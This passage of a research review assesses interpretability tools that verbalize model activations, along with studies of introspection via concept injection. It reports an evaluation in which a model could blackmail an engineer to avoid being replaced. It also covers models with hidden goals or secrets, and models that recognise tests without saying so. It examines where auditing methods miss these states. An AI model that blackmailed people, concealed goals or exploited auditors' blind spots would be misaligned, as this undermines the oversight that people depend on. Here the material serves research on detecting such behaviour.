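The targets' activations did contain the word, since the first oracle nearly always found it. The failing oracle's activations apparently contained it too. A simple classifier could identify the word from them far more often than chance, and removing the oracle's training from some of its middle layers made the right answer more likely. Bersia and Gaintseva also made targets that hid both "leaf" and "moon". An oracle trained on a model hiding one of these words gave that word a low probability and the other a much higher one.

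A likely explanation is that the hidden word influenced the activations throughout training but was hardly ever the answer to a question, so the oracle learned to ignore it. The autoencoder that dropped its constant sentence about Carthage may have done something similar. The evidence comes from one base model and five words, and the differences were smaller for targets trained to refuse requests for the secret. The NLA in the hidden-goal audit came from the audited model and did find its secret, so the blind spot is not inevitable. Still, an auditor whose verbalizer was trained on the audited model should not treat the verbalizer's failure to report a secret as evidence that the model has none. A second verbalizer, trained on the original model, would be a useful check.

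### Known groups and unpublished failures

Many planted-state studies have no comparison group. Even psychologists' studies of known groups, which Lilienfeld and colleagues criticized for overstating how useful a test is in practice, had one. Every secret-word model has a secret, and the question put to the verbalizer is usually worded as if there is one. In the hidden-goal audit, the agent was instructed to find the root cause of the model's misalignment, so it never had to decide whether the model was misaligned. These studies measure how often a method finds a secret that exists. To measure false alarms, the researchers would need to include models with similar fine-tuning but no secret, without telling the auditor which were which.

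Lilienfeld and colleagues analyzed projective tests for child sexual abuse and found that some instruments did better than chance, but independent teams had replicated almost none of the findings. Published studies also found larger differences between abused and comparison children than unpublished studies did, so someone who read only the journals would have considerably overestimated the tests. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen abused child would score higher than a randomly chosen comparison child 64% of the time by the published figure and 57% by the unpublished one, where 50% is chance.

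Several teams have now recovered secret words from activations, so the result has been replicated more than most projective scores have. But the teams are not fully independent, because they share authors, fine-tuned models and training recipes. Bersia and Gaintseva come closest to an outside replication because they trained their own targets. Their oracle succeeded 94% of the time, compared with the 21% that Karvonen and colleagues reported. Bersia and Gaintseva used a different base model and took activations from replies, some of which contained hints. Their fine-tuning data also contained no ordinary conversation, which made up 90% of the data for the models that Karvonen and colleagues tested. A success rate for "secret words" is therefore hard to interpret without a description of how the researchers made and queried the target.

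There is no good estimate of publication bias in research on activation descriptions, but one disappointing result shows how it could arise. Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same tasks as their oracle, giving it the text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They mention this only in a footnote because they were not confident enough in the experiment to offer it as strong evidence. Their caution is reasonable, but if researchers are more cautious about disappointing results than about encouraging ones, the published record will be too favourable.

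### From planted states to natural ones

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow secret may leave an unusually obvious trace. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that the secret word was often easiest to recover from tokens before the user's message, where the model has nothing to respond to yet. A verbalizer that recovers the word from those tokens has probably detected a lasting effect of the fine-tuning, which may be easier to find than a suspicion that arises midway through a conversation. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that realistic training changes a model in many more ways than their fine-tuning did.

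Some natural states can also be checked against a known answer. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing test whether descriptions reveal a writer's age or native language, or when a book was written. They knew the answers from the source of each text, and they removed texts that stated or directly implied them. Qwen3-8B was nearly always more accurate when it read an NLA's descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text, so the descriptions contained information that it could not or would not report when asked. However, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model would need the descriptions less.

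Another of their tests uses the target's behaviour as the criterion. Qwen3-8B answers a multiple-choice question in which a marker points to a wrong option. The researchers then remove the marker and conclude that it caused the error if Qwen switches to the right answer, but not if Qwen repeats the same wrong answer. A judge has to use only a description to determine which case occurred. Text inversion cannot distinguish the two cases, because the prompt contains a misleading marker in both.

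All these scores, and those for secret words and injected concepts, improved greatly during the first 100 of 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. The scores for secret words and injected concepts, which are both planted, then kept rising for most of the training. The scores for the marker test and the writer's age stayed flat. The scores for a book's period and for describing how the model solved a maths problem fell, even though the reconstructions of the activations were still improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training may replace information useful to an auditor with information that helps the reconstruction more. The flat scores might instead mean that the activations contain little more to find. In either case, an evaluator who used secret words to decide when to stop training could choose a verbalizer that is worse at describing natural states.

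The maths problems test whether a verbalizer can describe reasoning that the target does internally before writing an answer. In a related experiment, researchers gave Gemma-3-27B easy competition problems and told it to answer immediately. On the 123 easiest, it got 45 right. The NLA's description singled out Gemma's answer in 42% of those 45 cases, but in none of the 78 cases where Gemma was wrong. Gemma may have settled on its answer earlier when it was right, or the verbalizer may have recovered the problem and solved it itself, in which case it would tend to miss Gemma's mistakes. An oracle for Qwen3-8B showed more clearly that a verbalizer can solve the problem itself. When it received activations from the whole problem, it often wrote a convincing solution with the right answer, and seemed to do so just as often when Qwen had got the problem badly wrong.

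Bauer and colleagues built a test suite called AObench to measure progress on such tasks. Only two of its eleven tasks, secret words and invented people, come from the planted-state tests that Karvonen and colleagues used. The others include predicting the target's answer to a question and detecting that it is about to backtrack. Better training data, activations from several layers and stronger injection raised an oracle's average score from 0.244 to 0.435, where chance is 0. One task uses identical tokens that follow different earlier text and checks whether the oracle's answer changes. An oracle that reads only those tokens would fail this task, but one that recovers the earlier text could pass.

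The best result for a natural state came from asking the original oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given the last activation and 2.10 when given the last 50, which was better than Qwen3-8B did when given the full text. Other results were weaker. Oracles that Bauer and colleagues trained on specific tasks could match linear probes but never clearly beat them. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that an oracle could barely predict whether the target was about to answer A or B, with an AUROC of 0.55, even from the tokens immediately before the answer.

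### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, is a particularly hard case because the model's behaviour does not reliably reveal it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time and the older Opus 4.5 12.5%. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Counting only spontaneous remarks would have suggested that awareness had fallen. Asking afterwards is also imperfect, because the question may lead the model to a conclusion it had not reached during the task.

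Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore relied on indirect evidence, such as the comparison of tests with ordinary use described earlier. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts met this criterion, and in seven of those ten the model itself never mentioned a test. They set the 5% threshold near the 4% rate in ordinary programming work, but that rate comes from two of 50 transcripts. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 12%, so results just above 5% may be false alarms.

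In one evaluation, the model learns of an engineer's affair and could use blackmail to avoid being replaced. In some transcripts it writes that the scenario looks like a test, which provides a partial criterion for checking the NLA's descriptions. The NLA detected this awareness less often than the model expressed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute the gap to sampling, because a sample of 50 tokens from a long response can easily miss a short remark. But sampling does not explain why descriptions of tokens right next to such remarks also failed to mention a test. The NLA may therefore miss a good deal of awareness, so the lack of any mention of a test in its descriptions is only weak evidence that a model suspects nothing.

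Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a better criterion by building a model that signals its awareness of being tested. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that write the symbol § whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training removed most remarks about tests from the model's reasoning but kept the symbol in its answers. When a system prompt identified the model as a member of this family, it wrote the symbol on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark. The rate fell to 0.1% when the prompt added that this was not an evaluation.

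They then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before the model wrote it, using methods built on the original Qwen model. The table gives the median AUROC across four benchmarks for the best version of each method.

| Method | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activation Oracle | 0.632 |
| Linear probe | 0.661 |
| Jacobian Lens, which converts activations into likely words | 0.717 |

None was reliable. The researchers chose the best version of each after seeing the results, which somewhat inflates these figures. The oracle separated the cases about as well as projective tests separated abused children from others in the published studies. When the researchers turned off the oracle's training and again picked the best of 18 versions, the median was still 0.580, so the training added little.

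These results weaken the case for using oracles to detect evaluation awareness, but they aren't conclusive, because the symbol may not mark the state that auditors care about. The model wrote it mainly in response to exam-like formats. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it did so only 5% of the time unless the prompt said it was an evaluation. Across benchmarks, the symbol tended to appear on prompts where the original model had remarked on a test question, but not on those where it had suspected someone of testing its behaviour. On one benchmark, the opening word of the prompt predicted the symbol almost perfectly (AUROC 0.973), so a method could succeed there by using the text of the prompt.

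Donnelly and colleagues did not test NLAs. Running an NLA on their model would show whether the NLA's descriptions mention a test more often when the model is about to write the symbol. The comparison would need a baseline that predicts the symbol from the prompt alone. It would be most informative on prompts that share a format but only sometimes lead the model to write the symbol.

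## Checking each claim in a description separately

A planted-state test usually scores one claim, such as what the secret word is, and ignores the rest of the description. But an NLA writes several paragraphs about each activation, and an auditor who finds one part correct may believe the rest too. Lilienfeld and colleagues judged each Rorschach index separately for a particular purpose, and the claims in a description need to be judged separately too.

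### Discriminant validity

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that validating a psychological measure requires showing that it agrees with measures of the same trait that use other methods (convergent validity) and agrees less with measures of different traits (discriminant validity). Their classic example of failure is a test of social intelligence that Robert Thorndike studied in 1936. Three of its subtests, which covered memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognizing mental states, correlated with one another at only .23 to .31, but each correlated at .31 to .48 with a similar subtest from a test of general mental alertness. The scores were therefore not evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

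A score also depends on the method that produced it. In one study that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, schoolchildren rated one another for courtesy and honesty. The two sets of ratings correlated at .74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The children may mostly have been rating how much they liked each other.

Šekrst and Geld's objection about evaluation awareness concerns discriminant validity. Agreement between mentions of a test in the descriptions and a linear probe for suspicion would be convergent evidence, but the claim about suspicion would have no discriminant validity if those mentions agreed just as well with a probe for exam-style formatting.

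### Descriptions that identify their activation

Psychologists used to check projective interpretations by blind matching. A judge had to pair several personality sketches, written from test protocols, with several case histories. Like Forer's shuffled sketches, this guards against the Barnum effect, but one distinctive detail can be enough to produce a correct match. If one sketch mentions a preoccupation with the sea and one of the patients is a sailor, the judge will probably pair them correctly even if the rest of the sketch is wrong.

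Denamganaï ran a similar test on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using the NLA's own reconstructor to turn each description into a vector and comparing that vector with the activations from 40 conversations. The right activation was the closest 95% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance. Another model then changed only one claim in each description. In one case, it changed the user's interest from trademark to copyright compliance. With the altered descriptions, the right activation was still the closest 94.9% of the time.

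The reconstructor did little better than chance at picking the original description over the altered one. The original came closer to the activation in 60.2% of comparisons (95% interval 47% to 73%).

The geometry explains why one claim matters so little. The reconstruction from an unaltered description already misses the true activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one word moves it by about 1.6 degrees, nearly at right angles to the existing error. At such small angles Pythagoras' theorem is a good approximation, so the new error is

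√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

The 0.06-degree increase matches what Denamganaï measured for falsified claims. Light paraphrases that kept every claim the same increased the error by 1.78 degrees on average. A score based on this error would therefore tend to rank a false claim in the original wording above a true one in new words.

The 60.2% figure may understate how well the reconstructor performs, because Denamganaï assumed that the original descriptions were true. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, only 7.6% of the claims from a normally trained NLA for the same model were plausible. Some of the alterations therefore probably replaced one false claim with another, leaving no true claim for any judge to pick. A person with access to the conversation could have checked the word "trademark" immediately, but Denamganaï did not compare the reconstructor with such a person.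 Denamganaï also did not test claims about the model's plans or intentions, which cannot be verified from the conversation.

### Claims that the reconstruction ignores

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the reconstruction depends on each claim. A language model changed one claim in a description to a different value, and the reconstructor processed both versions. The effect of claim c is

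Δ(c) = r(z) − r(z with c changed)

where z is the description and r measures how well its reconstruction matches the activation. A score of 0 means that the match is no better than with an unrelated activation, and 1 is a perfect match. Dingeto calls a claim "grounded" if changing it lowers r by more than a chosen threshold.

On ordinary web text, the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA had an average r of 0.84. Yet of 1,517 specific claims, only 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. These percentages are lower bounds because the method is not very sensitive. In a control, it recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

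Repetition probably hides some dependence too. The rabbit description mentions rabbits 13 times, so changing one mention leaves 12 others for the reconstructor to use. In another of Dingeto's tests, a paraphrase kept 89% of the reconstruction score, but masking all the content words left only 4%, so the words do matter collectively. The reconstructor seems to rely on the general subject of a description and very little on any single detail.

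The edits need checking as well. One model that Dingeto tried as an editor made valid changes only 68% of the time. Most of its invalid edits also rewrote the surrounding text, which inflated the share of claims counted as grounded about sevenfold. The final figures come from a different editor, whose changes were valid 99% of the time.

Even a grounded claim can be false. Dingeto trained NLAs on small models that read invented stories, so that every fact was known. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The NLA's description scored 0.94, and the table lists its claims one by one.

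| Claim in the description | True? | Drop in r when changed |
|---|---|---|
| The character is Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| She is at the market | No, in a forest | 0.10 |
| She is carrying a mirror | No, a compass | 0.11 |
| She goes on to paint | No, to juggle | 0.14 |
| She finally finds a shell | No, a bead | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false claims and hardly at all on the true one. During training, the verbalizer and the reconstructor had apparently learned a private code in which "market" conveyed something about the activation unrelated to markets. With a second, separately trained reconstructor that had not learned the code, the share of grounded claims in the affected categories fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims stayed grounded.

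The NLAs for real language models show less sign of private codes. When Denamganaï had an outside model rewrite descriptions without changing their meaning, the median rewrite moved the reconstruction by only 2.1% of the distance to another activation's description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that translating descriptions into French also worsened reconstruction only slightly. So the reconstructors mostly use the ordinary meanings of words, but the claims can still be false.

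Using the reconstruction score to detect false claims would also be risky. Dingeto replaced true words in descriptions with false ones, choosing whichever false word kept the score highest. The score fell about 87% less than it did with a random false word. A linear probe that reads the activation directly was a better check, but only for words that Dingeto had trained the target model to keep easy to read. The training did not help the probe on other words.

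### How many claims are false

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the usefulness and truth of descriptions separately. To measure usefulness, they had a language model judge answer questions about the source text, such as which of ten passages came next, after seeing only the description. A second judge measured truth by checking each claim in the description against the source text. The table shows their results for the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models.

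| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Right continuation chosen from ten |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

One example shows how a description can be both useful and wrong. The source text gives Jonn Hart as a stage name and Di'Jonn Grizzell as the man's real name. The description gives his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then his surname as Gellell, then his full name as Tracy Ellzell. Anyone who believed the description would be wrong about the name, but it would still help them choose a continuation about a performer's name over one about plumbing.

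A fairer test compares a description with one of another text on the same subject. Lek and colleagues paired similar texts and wrote a question for each pair whose answer differs between the two texts. In their example, the texts are "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and the question is who lent the book. A description that mentions only lending doesn't help answer the question. The judge received either the right description or the one for the other text in the pair.

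Without a description, the judge gave the right answer a probability of about 50%. Late in training, the right description raised this to between 68% and 82%, and the other text's description lowered it to between 8% and 20%. These are geometric averages, converted from the logarithmic scores that Lek and colleagues report for the NLAs they trained. The descriptions therefore contain some specific information, even though most of their claims are false.

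Confabulation also rose as reconstruction improved. Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models and combined the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing defects into one index. During training, this index correlated with reconstruction quality at .78, .96 and .90. Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate whether or not one causes the other, so these correlations alone are weak evidence that better reconstruction requires more confabulation.

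The usual objective does not seem to reward every correct claim in a description, because the best reconstruction depends only on the average of all the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and the description correctly rules out up and down. Left and right average to zero, as all four directions did, so the verbalizer gets no credit for the correct claim. A new method, Flow-NLA, is meant to fix this. Its reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the description to help remove the noise, which is easier when two directions have been ruled out.

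Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78–84% to 61–73% on the three models, which is a clear improvement but still a majority. Usefulness stayed about the same. Lek and colleagues left out predictions of future text and claims about hidden computation, which are often what an auditor most wants to know.

### Themes, repetition and other methods

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions contain many false claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training on Claude models, but not on the open models. They recommend reading descriptions for their themes, giving more weight to a claim that recurs across tokens, and checking conclusions by other methods.

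*How robust are natural language autoencoders* supports the advice about themes. It reports that 64% of the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of its claims about details. False details tend to be close to the truth. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a particular chronicle that the text did not mention. But themes are easier to get right partly because a theme fits more texts than a detail does, so their accuracy means little without mismatched controls.

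Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a verbalizer to describe the activations at the last ten tokens of each text, then counted how often each claim about the final token also appeared at the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more often true. Recurrence is a useful guide, but the ten descriptions come from one verbalizer and from activations that share most of their context, so a claim the verbalizer makes by default would recur too.

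They also deleted claims one at a time. Removing a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, and removing a false but related claim harmed it more than removing an unrelated one. They report that the differences were noisy and call the reconstructor a weak check on individual claims. Šekrst and Geld argue that a reconstructor that rewards closeness to the subject would produce this ordering, because true claims are usually the closest.

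Šekrst and Geld also point out that all the deleted claims were about the input text. They distinguish between identifying a state and explaining what it does. Suppose a description correctly reports that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation, in which case replacing the second with a false explanation might hardly change the score. Neither the deletion experiment nor the work of Denamganaï or Lek and colleagues tested claims about what a state does. The error rate for claims about the text is the best available estimate for these claims, but it could be too high or too low.

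Checking descriptions by other methods has produced the most convincing results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a rigged tool that returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, supported this account. For the unexpected Russian reply, the descriptions led the researchers to search the training data, where they found translated prompts paired with untranslated replies.

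Šekrst and Geld object that this advice works best where an auditor has little need for it. An auditor can check an explanation of ordinary behaviour by steering the model or searching its training data, but has no comparable way to confirm an unspoken belief. This is a serious problem for claims about evaluation awareness. It seems less absolute for claims about hidden goals, because a goal that came from training may have left evidence in the training data.

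### Editing a description to change behaviour

Editing a description and observing the target model can test claims that the input text can't settle. In the rabbit-to-mouse experiment described earlier, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added the difference between the two reconstructions, Δ, to the target's activation h:

h → h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the edit. When α was 0.5 or higher, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, but the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new endings were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

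Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words have an effect, but not that this confirms the description. The word "mouse" leads the reconstructor to a different region of activation space, and adding the difference pushes the target there. This shows that the word picks out a state that can affect the output, but leaves open whether the original state served as a plan for the rhyme, as the description said.

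The edit is also hard to interpret because it changed 22 words, and seven of those changes replaced carrots with cheese. The target may have written about a mouse without planning to, because the added vector made it represent the first line as being about cheese. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report only the combined edit. Changing the carrots and the rabbit separately would show which change is responsible.

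The earlier experiment with odd and even numbers avoids this problem. But Šekrst and Geld suggest that the added vector may work like a new instruction, as if the prompt had stated that even numbers were penalized. The model could then change its answer even if it previously had no belief about rewards. The behaviour is also fragile. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that changing the size of the reward greatly altered how often the model gave even numbers, and they could not reproduce the experiment with the public version of the model.

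### A worked example

The rabbit description suits a claim-by-claim check because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published it in full. The evaluator first splits the description into claims, counting repeated mentions as one. The evaluator then marks each claim as a theme, a detail or a prediction and compares it with the prompt.

| Claim | Type | Comparison with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The text is playful verse | Theme | Supported |
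| Someone grabs a carrot | Detail | Supported |
| A header reads "Foolish poetry!" | Detail | False |
| Someone asks for help with rhymes | Detail | False |
| A line mentions a white jacket | Detail | False |
| The last token is "rabbit" | Detail | False |
| The next line will reveal a rabbit | Prediction | The prompt cannot settle it |

Four of the six claims about the prompt are false, so the evaluator can discard them as reports of what the target read. The evaluator should not accept the prediction just because it appears beside two true claims. The target's own ending supports the prediction, but the verbalizer may still have guessed it.

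Next, the evaluator can swap in the description of a nearly identical input. They could change the line so that the person had to peel the carrot, and check that the target now ends the couplet differently. A reader would then get one of the two descriptions and choose between the two endings. If the description of the peeling line mentions a rabbit just as often, the word probably comes from the carrot and is poor evidence of a plan. If each description helps the reader choose the right ending, the prediction is more specific than an association with carrots, although the verbalizer could still have worked out the rhyme from the words of the line.

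The evaluator then changes one claim at a time and measures the effect on the reconstruction. Replacing "rabbit" everywhere would change both the false claim about the last token and the prediction about the next line, so a large drop in reconstruction quality could come from either. It is better to correct the last token and leave the prediction alone, then change the prediction and leave the last token alone. Each edit needs a control that changes a similar number of words elsewhere in the description, and a second reconstructor would help to detect a private code. A drop would show that the reconstruction depends on the claim, but no drop would be only weak evidence that it doesn't, because the method is insensitive.

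The last step is to intervene on the target. The evaluator would edit the description in two ways, once replacing the carrot with cheese and once changing only the predicted animal, then add each resulting difference to the target's activation at the same strength. If the cheese edit is enough to produce a mouse, the published result is weak evidence of a plan. If only the animal edit produces one, the state that the prediction picks out can affect the rhyme independently of the first line's subject. Even then, the target may have had no plan before the edit. The evaluator would use the fine-tuned copy proposed earlier to test whether the description follows what the target is going to write.

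## Judging a model's reports about its own injected concepts

In concept injection, one model is both target and verbalizer, so an evaluator no longer has to separate the knowledge of two models. But one reply can contain several claims, and the evidence for them differs a good deal. For example, a model might report that it detects an injected thought, identify the thought as being about bread, and explain that it noticed the thought because nobody had mentioned food.

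### Lindsey's results

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* counted a trial as a success only if the model replied coherently, said it noticed an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported one, although their actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%.

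The last condition rules out replies like the "amphitheaters" one, in which the model may have inferred the injection from its own words. If the model reports the injection before its words reveal it, the information must have reached the answer through the model's internal computation.

This argument doesn't rule out a simpler internal explanation, that the vector might just make "yes" more likely. Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and "yes" became no more common. He also considered whether a "bread" vector might push the model to claim an injection just because doing so lets it mention bread. In another version of the prompt, he told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could then mention bread without claiming an injection, but it still detected 18% of injections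 in 50 trials.

The size of the disturbance does not seem to explain the reports either. The model reported nothing for random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the usual setting, and even then it reported something in only 9 of 100 trials.

The low false-alarm rate depends on how a model was trained. Anthropic had trained some versions of the same Claude models to avoid refusing requests, and these versions often reported injections that had not happened. Models trained only to predict text did no better than chance. An evaluator therefore can't assume that two versions of a model have the same false-alarm rate.

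### Larger samples in open models

The table shows Lederman and Mahowald's detection rates on 821 concepts and how often the models named the right concept, at the worst and best layers for each.

| Model | Detected an injection | Named the right concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% |

Qwen was best at detecting concepts injected at layer 30 and best at naming concepts injected at layer 70.

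These percentages leave out incoherent replies, which were common at high strengths and some later layers. The filter allowed settings at which as few as 5% of replies were coherent. At such a setting, a 50% detection rate would mean the model detected the injection in only 2.5% of all trials. Lindsey counted incoherent replies as failures and required the model to name the injected concept correctly, so Qwen's 53.9% against Claude's 20% does not mean that Qwen did better.

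### Yes-answers to absurd questions

Both open models passed a version of Lindsey's check with unrelated questions. Under injection, Qwen said that penguins live at the North Pole in only 0.1% of trials. It did worse when an absurd question imitated the wording of the real one. In one version, the experimenter claimed that on half of the trials they gave the model the sensation of having hands, then asked whether it had hands it could feel. With the strongest injection at layer 30, Qwen said yes 29% of the time. When asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, it said yes in 16.3% of coherent replies at the same setting, but always answered correctly without an injection.

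An injection evidently makes Qwen more likely to accept strange claims in this format. Ordinary control trials cannot reveal this bias because they have no injection. Lederman and Mahowald report that Qwen detected real injections 30–60% of the time in the settings used for these tests, so the bias probably explains some of its detections but not all.

In another control, the experimenters injected a concept into a model reading a transcript of the experiment on a different model, and asked it whether a thought had been injected into that other model. The transcript contained no evidence either way, yet at many layers the reading model said yes about as often as when it was asked about itself.

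At some early layers, however, the models reported injections in themselves much more often than in the other model. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this gap as evidence that the models have direct access to their own states. They have since lost confidence in that interpretation because the question about the other model came in a longer prompt. When they asked a model about itself in an equally long transcript, detection at the early layers fell too. When they asked about another model in a short prompt, models answered yes much more often, though often still less than in the original test. The remaining gap is some evidence for direct access, but it is hard to rely on because the results change so much with the wording.

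### Separating detection from naming

If a model detected an injection by recognizing the concept, anything that affected its ability to name the concept should also affect its ability to detect the injection. Lederman and Mahowald tested this prediction in three ways.

First, they gave the model a hint by replacing its usual reply to the instructions, "Ok.", with the concept itself, so that it appeared to have said "Bread." for no reason. The hint alone did not lead either model to report an injection. When there was an injection, the hint improved naming more than detection at every layer. At Qwen's layer 35, correct naming rose from 6.1% to 23.8%, while the largest gain in detection at any layer was from 22.7% to 34.1%. The size of the effect is uncertain because Qwen's detection rates without the hint are lower here than in the main experiment, and the paper does not explain why.

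Second, they stopped the injection just before Qwen began its reply. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was at layer 50 or later. At those layers, many correct names seem to come from the vector pushing the concept's name into the reply as Qwen writes it. At layers 20 to 40, stopping the injection did not significantly change how often Qwen mentioned the concept, so information about it must have survived from the prompt.

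Third, they measured when the concept's name appeared in the reply. Wrong names came after about 12 words. Correct names came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 words for injections at layer 35. This fits their view that Qwen starts from a default such as "apple", which the vector takes time to override.

These experiments support treating detection and naming as separate abilities. They give less support to the claim that detection does not depend on the injected concept at all. Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", so the choice of concept affects whether the model detects the injection.

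### A mechanism for detection

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the parts of a model responsible for each ability. They worked mainly with Gemma-3-27B, 500 concepts and a tool that separates parts of the model's computation into features. Lindsey is a coauthor, so the study is not fully independent of the original.

The experimenters found two groups of features. The first, which they call gates, promotes the answer "No" and is most active when there is no injection. The second contains hundreds of thousands of features that respond to changes in particular directions. When a concept is injected, some of these features become more active and suppress the gates, which lets the model answer "Yes". Different concepts activate different features in the second group, but these act on the same gates. This could explain how a model can notice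 a change without being able to name it.

To test the gates, the researchers reset them to the values they have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They measured naming separately by starting the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and letting it fill in the concept. Resetting the gates lowered correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so naming relies largely on other parts of the model.

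The study also gives a better reason to doubt that injections are detected only because they push the model towards answering "yes". If a single direction in the activations made the model say yes, adding a vector along that direction would raise the rate of yes-answers and subtracting it would lower the rate. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between their vectors, then injected the same difference with its sign reversed. For 23.3% of the pairs, the model detected both injections.

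The ability to tell trials with an injection from trials without one appears to come from training on preferences. Before Gemma was trained to act as an assistant, it reported an injection in 42.3% of trials without one and in about the same share of trials with one. Another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, has published versions from each stage of training, and the first that could tell the two kinds of trial apart was the one trained to prefer one reply over another. The training data was not specifically about introspection, and no single type of data was necessary.

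### Signals that the answer leaves out

Training a model to be an assistant may also teach it to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction that Gemma uses to refuse requests, detection at a lower strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%. False alarms also rose, from 0% to 7.3%, so most positive reports would be wrong if injections were rare. Adding a single trained vector instead raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts left out of the vector's training, without causing false alarms.

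Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, looked for internal signals of an injection in a model whose answers deny one. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed a fixed first exchange, then removed the injection and asked the model about it. The model had generated no text during the injection, so any information about it had to come from stored activations.

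Asked directly, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the researchers added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states and quoted Lindsey's results, the probabilities rose to 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. They also estimated the model's answer at intermediate layers by converting the activations there into next-word probabilities. The signal for "yes" was strongest a few layers before the end, then fell sharply in the last two or three.

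Lederman and Mahowald saw the same pattern in their two models. When a model denied the injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. Injection lowered this ratio on unrelated questions, so a general push towards "yes" is unlikely to explain the increase.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested whether the later activations identified the concept. They chose nine concepts, including love, bread and programming, and asked the model to pick the injected one by number from a shuffled list. A perfect answer would carry log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, where each bit halves the number of equally likely candidates. The model's internal probabilities carried 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it. The best of 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits, but even with that prompt the model never identified "cats" or "bread".

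Random noise would not identify concepts, so these results show that information about the injection persists, but not that the model recognizes this information as the result of an injection. Lederman and Mahowald make this objection, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept it, noting that the concept was easiest to recover under prompts where detection was no better than chance.

The document helped both Qwen models in the study but lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2% to 37.9%. A model's denial under one prompt is therefore weak evidence about what its activations contain.

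### Training a model to report injections

Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, trained DeepSeek-7B, a small model, to report accurately on injected concepts. Each injection affected only the last token of the prompt. Half of the training examples included an injection, and on these the model learned to write that it detected an injected thought about the concept. On the other half, it learned to deny detecting one.

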